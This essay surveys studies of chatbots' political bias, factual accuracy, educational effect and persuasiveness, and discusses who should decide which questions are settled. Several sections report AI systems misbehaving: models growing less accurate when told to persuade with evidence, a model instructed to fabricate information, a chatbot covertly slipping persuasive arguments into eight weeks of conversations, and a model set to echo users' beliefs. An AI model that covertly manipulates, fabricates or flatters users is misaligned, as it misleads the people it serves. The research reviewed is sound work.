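In NewsBench, about 90% of chatbot answers about the midterm elections had a material flaw. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. At least 54% of all the election answers must therefore have failed only for a partisan lean or for their sources, such as a citation to foreign state media. Good sources did not guarantee accuracy, since Claude had the best source score of the four chatbots and still made factual errors.

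A chatbot's accuracy, like its slant, varies with the test. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about same-day news in February 2026. Many scored above 90%, but the questions were multiple choice, and accuracy dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise.

### Neutral answers that leave out facts

The 15-country study by the Media and Journalism Research Center used human experts instead of automated graders. It covered 30 topics, such as elections in Egypt, secularism in France and the health service in Romania. For each topic, a specialist wrote or checked a one-paragraph summary. Other experts used the summary for orientation and rated, from 1 to 5, the paragraphs that the free versions of eight chatbots produced during 2025. The table gives the range of the country averages.

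| Dimension | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 3.75 (Argentina, Indonesia) | 4.69 (UK) |
| Tone | 4.00 (Argentina, Indonesia) | 4.56 (UK) |
| Factuality | 3.75–3.81 (Mexico, Romania, Colombia) | 4.38 (Brazil, Egypt) |
| Balance | 3.38 (Peru) | 4.12 (Brazil) |

The UK and Spain had some of the highest neutrality scores but were not in the top four for factuality. These comparisons are rough because each country had its own topics and another panel might have given different ratings.

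The experts' notes are more informative than the averages, and they show that neutral answers often left out concrete facts. On Romanian healthcare, the chatbots described low spending, staff shortages and informal payments, but mostly omitted the hospital fires, the infection scandals and the patients who had to buy their own supplies. On French secularism, they mentioned debates about headscarves but frequently left out the laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021 that people were arguing about. Phan and colleagues describe a similar pattern as "encyclopedia prose", short, generic text that avoids detectable bias by saying almost nothing of substance.

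The prompts' request for brief descriptions explains only some of the omissions, because the experts' own summaries were just a paragraph long. Chatbots can also be specific while keeping a neutral tone. On LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt, several gave detailed and restrained accounts of police raids, online entrapment and forced medical examinations. The research centre attributes the difference largely to decades of coverage of that subject by human rights groups and international media.

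The scores don't measure omissions well. Factuality mainly covers whether the stated facts are right, and one-sided omissions count under balance, so no score measures completeness separately. The overall score is a plain average of all four, which makes omissions even harder to see.

Grok had the highest overall score in this study, 4.59, but the worst error rate in NewsBench. The versions, questions and scoring differed. The experts praised Grok for rich and recent detail, whereas NewsBench penalises an answer for a single mistake, and a detailed answer has more chances to contain one. Both results may be right, but a buyer would draw opposite conclusions from them about how well Grok informs its users.

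### Reward models trained on true statements

Accuracy and a lack of measured bias might even conflict. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* using reward models, which score text so that developers can train a chatbot to write text that scores highly. They trained language models of three sizes separately on each of four sets of true and false statements, covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts. The 12 resulting models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics.

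Left-wing statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 cases, and larger models usually leaned further left. One possible explanation is that some facts are coded as partisan. If the evidence on climate change fits left-wing statements better, a model that has learned to score true statements higher will score those higher too. The other possible explanation is that the data were biased. The compilers may have chosen facts, sources or wordings that resemble left-wing writing, and the models may have learned to score such writing higher.

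Fulay and colleagues tried to rule out two forms of bias in the data, political content and writing style. They removed explicitly political items, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. To test for style, they trained a very simple model that used only short sequences of words. It did not show a similar lean on three of the datasets, but it did on the everyday facts, so style may explain the result there.

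The results by topic don't fully support either reading. Based on the published coefficients, the models preferred left-wing statements by about 0.23 points on labor unions but only 0.07 on climate change, where partisan-coded facts are the most plausible explanation. On the death penalty, they preferred right-wing statements by about 0.15. Unions and the death penalty both raise questions of value that scientific facts alone can't answer, so the models probably drew on associations from their earlier training. GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements and may have written better ones for one side, which could also have affected the results.

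The experiment used small models that are now old, and no later study cited here repeats it with a current chatbot. But a 2025 persuasion study in *Nature* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found a related imbalance in chatbots that argued for political candidates. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News) reports that more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai report in a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that claims for right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate across countries and models. This happened even though the chatbots were instructed to be truthful (Nature Asia, 2025).

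This result, too, has more than one explanation. The available arguments for those candidates may have rested on weaker evidence, the models may have learned less of the good evidence for them, or the fact-checking may have leaned left. Whatever the cause, a test that compares the persuasiveness of paired essays also needs a fact-check of both.

### Whether chatbots make users better informed

An accurate answer is useful only if the user learns from it. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn from chatbots, in a study at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They recruited 1,147 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to use a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or ordinary internet search. Each person researched two of four issues: climate change,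 immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Before and after the research, participants rated their agreement with 16 statements on a seven-point scale. Half of the statements were true, and these came from reports by think tanks of differing political orientations.

Doing research raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones, with an estimated effect of 0.26 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The effects were small in everyday terms, with average shifts of 0.08 to 0.18 points on the seven-point scale in the paper's chart. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 (interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

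Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search work equally well, which is somewhat stronger than their data support. They had decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The usual rule for establishing equivalence requires the whole interval to fall within that range, but theirs extends past both ends. The results are compatible with people learning about 30% less from chatbots than from search, or about two-thirds more. The results also make it unlikely that these chatbots left people worse informed than before.

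In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Both instructions should worsen its slant score, but users' knowledge changed about as much as it did with ordinary GPT-4o (a difference of 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). This is the closest available test of whether slant reduces learning, and there was no sign of a reduction, at least in short sessions.

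The trials also found that people who researched an issue moved towards progressive views on it, about as far with search as with a chatbot. Without the search group, readers might have attributed the shift to the chatbot's bias. Comparing a chatbot with search, or with a balanced briefing written by people, therefore makes a change of opinion much easier to interpret.

Other research on learning is less conclusive. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a voting-advice chatbot generally said that they understood politics better, but the study didn't test whether they did, and people who liked AI reported larger gains. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) examined which features of a chatbot's answers are associated with gains in knowledge. According to its subtitle, engagement and efficacy (people's confidence in their own political understanding) "matter more than explanations".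 Average gains can also hide differences between groups. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* (Jaidka and Furniturewala) reports that searching with a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

Perceived bias can also limit what people learn from a chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. Telling people beforehand that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction of their misconceptions by 28%.

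### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to change the person's mind, and the researchers then compared participants' opinions with a control group's on a 100-point scale. They also used a language model, which they had checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

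Instructing a model to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive approach. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. Combining the most persuasive settings raised the estimated effect from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16.0% to 29.7%.

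The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and a model that makes many claims will eventually run out of accurate ones. Training some models to imitate successful conversations raised their share of accurate claims by about five percentage points and barely changed how persuasive they were.

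Training a chatbot to fill paired essays with evidence could raise its even-handedness score while adding false claims to both essays.

Effects in ordinary use may be much smaller. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a custom chatbot. For some, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 standard deviations in another group after one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments appeared in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people given the chatbot that made them never saw one. As a group, these people still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than people with the unmodified version did.

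These experiments suggest a way to check a bias score against a chatbot's effects on users. A tester could build several versions of one chatbot with different slant scores, randomly assign people to use one for a few weeks, and then measure what they know and believe. The knowledge test should include facts that are awkward for each party, with each set scored separately. Otherwise a chatbot that teaches only the facts one side likes could do as well as a balanced one. If the scores predicted neither knowledge nor opinion, they might still describe the text correctly, but a low slant score would be weak evidence that the chatbot serves its users better.

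### When a question does not call for neutrality

In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had harmed society more. As Hall recounts in *AI's Political Architecture*, Gemini replied that both were bad and that each person had to decide for themselves. The answer takes no side and treats the two men alike, so it would pass a test of expressed opinions. But hardly anyone disputes the correct answer, so neutrality was the wrong standard. Google quickly fixed the problem.

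A tester therefore has to sort questions before scoring the answers. Fisher and colleagues classified 44 practical questions about voting as needing no form of neutrality, because official websites give the answer. Forum AI's graders also first decide whether a prompt is factual, loaded, open-ended, a question about what should happen, or a request to argue one side, and each type has its own rule. A grader that treats a settled question as open will reward what Gemini did.

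Newer evidence on false balance is more encouraging. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that models did not move away from a scientific consensus when a user expressed doubt. But some models' robustness was accidental and did not carry over to longer conversations or other subjects.

### Who decides that evidence is settled

In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Hall, who advises the company, argues that independent experts from across the political spectrum should decide which questions are settled and which are open. AI companies have commercial interests and lack specialist knowledge of subjects such as a war in the Middle East. A government that ruled on individual answers would be controlling information, and it has its own stake in the result. Experts can also explain their reasons, which others can then challenge.

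However, experts can be wrong together, and the people who select them influence the verdict. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that "expert consensus is not the same as objective truth" and that another panel might have set different standards. When their experts can't agree, a larger group decides, if necessary by majority vote, so an answer can be labeled correct while experts still dispute it. Goldfarb and colleagues also cite research in which expert judgment was reliable only where people got regular feedback on their mistakes, and poor at long-range political prediction. Hall himself wrote in 2025 that he did not want an "'expert'-driven monoculture" to determine what counts as evidence.

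Letting ordinary voters decide would make the decision more legitimate, but a popular mistake could then be treated as settled fact. I think the decision has two parts, and different people should make each. People who know the studies should judge whether carbon prices have reduced emissions. How strong the evidence must be before a chatbot stops presenting the other side is partly a value judgment, and voters have as much claim to make it as economists do.

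Outsiders need to see which questions a tester treated as settled, and on what evidence, but testers also need to keep their test prompts secret. Forum AI publishes its standards but not its prompts, so critics can't check how it classified a particular question. It could reduce this conflict by publishing the prompts it retires, with their classifications and any dissenting opinions from the panel.
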